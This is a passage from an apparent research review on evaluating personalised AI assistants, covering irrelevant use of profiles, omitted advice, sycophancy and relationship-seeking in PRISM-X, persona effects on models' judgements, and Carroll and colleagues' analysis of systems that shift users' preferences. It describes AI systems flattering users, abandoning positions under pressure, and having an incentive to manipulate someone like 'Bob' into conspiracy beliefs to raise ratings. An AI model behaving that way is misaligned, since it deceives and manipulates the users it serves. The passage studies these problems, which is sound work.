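Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are too few to establish this, and the smallest one had the lowest score with a single preference. The prompt, which told the models to judge whether each preference applied, may also have affected the results. A similar reminder reduced the share of fully correct cases from 48% to 13% on failures collected from a commercial assistant.

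Training on profiles can cause the same problem. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo describe a trained model that answered a question about hazardous incidents by referring to the user's interest in the film *Barbie* and the animated series *Tamako Market*. Wang and colleagues had a language model score replies from 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references. Adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score only from 100 to 97.3, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell to 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 10.7. Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information helped a great deal, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score with a profile and memories from 15.6 to 91.0.

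A personalized reply can also leave out useful advice, which users can't see as they can an unnecessary mention of their hobbies. To measure this, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas. They pooled the suggestions from all the answers into about 20 options per request and marked the ones that would be useful to each persona. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without a profile and 34.2% with one. Having the model first consider whether the personal information was necessary helped only a little. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below its 86.5% without personal information.

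A lower percentage is not always a fault, because a user may want a short, well-chosen list. But the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. Women may be satisfied with an assistant's advice even if it never mentions a useful career option to them.

### Agreement and flattery

In PRISM-X, the trial with 530 returning participants, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the systems' replies for several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. Both figures combine personalised and pooled tuning, so they don't show that adapting to an individual increases either trait.

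Participants rewarded both traits. With reply length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of relationship-seeking with one 1.11 points higher. By a rough calculation, the tuned models' increases correspond to

0.50 × 2.25 + 0.63 × 1.11 ≈ 1.8 rating points.

That is more than the 1.5-point gap between personalised and pooled tuning, so a modest difference in flattery could decide which of two similar methods scores higher. The tuned models also gave more specific answers, which participants valued even more. A preference score adds these good and bad changes together.

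Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, directly tested the effect of giving models personal information. They distinguish affective alignment (warmth and tone) from epistemic independence (whether a model's judgements withstand the user's opinions). Nine models answered the same questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, and GPT-4o mini compared the two replies. The table shows how often the personalised reply had more of each quality, averaged over the models. A score of 50% means no difference.

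| Setting | Emotional validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Debate | – | – | 70.4% |

Personalised replies were warmer and more cautious, but did not always agree more with the user. When given a persona, the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. In a further test with Qwen3 235B, replacing the persona with neutral text produced no such change, but demographic facts alone did. The reported percentages measure how often a reply changed in a given direction, but not by how much.

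Kelley and Riedl also had Qwen3 235B defend a position through ten rounds of objections. Giving the model its opponent's persona did not make it significantly more likely to abandon its position. When the opponent also drew on invented personal experiences, the odds that the model would abandon its position were about 2.4 times as high. This shows that personal stories make the model more likely to give up its position, but it is weak evidence about adaptation because the stories changed the arguments themselves.

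Wang and colleagues reached a different result from Kelley and Riedl on moral judgement. Both studies used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected users whom other readers had judged to be at fault. In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with these users 67.5% of the time without a profile, and more often with one. Kelley and Riedl found no significant change in how any of their nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned blame. They had rewritten the posts in neutral language, and their personas consisted of demographic facts and personality traits. Wang and colleagues' profiles also included preferences and emotional states, which may give a model more to agree with.

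Wang and colleagues also reversed the preference in a user's profile and asked the same question again. The reply switched sides in 94.8% of cases. A fixed suite can include this control by asking for a neutral assessment under two profiles with opposite opinions. If the assessment changes, the profile has influenced it when it shouldn't have.

### When the system changes what the user wants

An adaptive system may talk to the same person for months and change that person's preferences. The person's later ratings then partly measure the system's own influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a reward R_θ that depends on the user's state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may have a different reward before and after the change.

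In one of their examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Suppose a day of this content is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences and +100 by the ones he acquires after the first day. A day without it is worth 0. Three days of conspiracy content then have very different totals:

| Preferences used as the standard | Total over three days |
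|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's preferences on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A system that maximises Bob's daily ratings therefore has an incentive to change him, even though he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two states of mind, this incentive always appears over a long enough period if the changed user can give higher average ratings than the unchanged one. Shorter periods don't remove the problem, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises ratings immediately and does its damage later.

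A system scored on the user's **earlier preferences** gets no credit for making Bob like something he used to reject. But it also gets no credit for changes that the user has good reason to welcome, such as a cook's new interest in harder recipes. It may even have to make someone unhappy to score well. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The assistant that best serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and to remain one.

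People often judge advice better once they have seen its results, which is a reason to score a system by the user's later preferences. But this method gives a perfect score to a system that successfully manipulates the user, because it ignores the user's earlier objections.

**Reflective preferences** are those a person would have with better information and time to think. Nobody can observe them directly, so the tester has to make a moral judgement about which preferences are the right ones. A stated long-term goal is a practical substitute. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios in which such a goal conflicts with an immediate wish, for example when someone whose goal is to avoid injury wants to do extreme workouts. Over ten rounds of pressure, Qwen3 235B's responses increasingly favoured the immediate wish. This substitute is imperfect because people sometimes give up a goal for good reasons.

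A trial can measure whether the system changed its users. Having users rate a frozen system on two dates can show whether their standards have changed, but not why. To find out whether the assistant is the cause, the tester can randomly assign users to an adaptive or a frozen assistant and have both groups judge the same response pairs before and after. Suppose both groups choose the shorter reply in 40% of pairs at the start. Three months later, the share is 60% among users of an adaptive assistant that has come to write short replies, and 45% among users of the frozen one. The adaptive assistant accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point increase in the first group.

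For example, if method P writes short replies and method Q writes long ones, P might be preferred to Q in 40% of the original judgements, 45% of the control group's later judgements and 60% of the later judgements by P's own users. Five days may be enough for some effects to appear, as Akbulut and colleagues found differences in advice-seeking and information-sharing between users of personalised and ordinary chatbots, though the chatbots' instructions also differed.

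Carroll and colleagues propose a criterion that avoids choosing one standard. A system's influence is unambiguously desirable if, in every state of mind they could reach, the user would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. A tester could approximate this by requiring a method to beat the unadapted model on both the earlier and the later judgements. The criterion can be so strict that only doing nothing satisfies it, as in Bob's case. A tutor who teaches a reluctant pupil to love grammar would also fail it if the pupil originally preferred to have no lessons.
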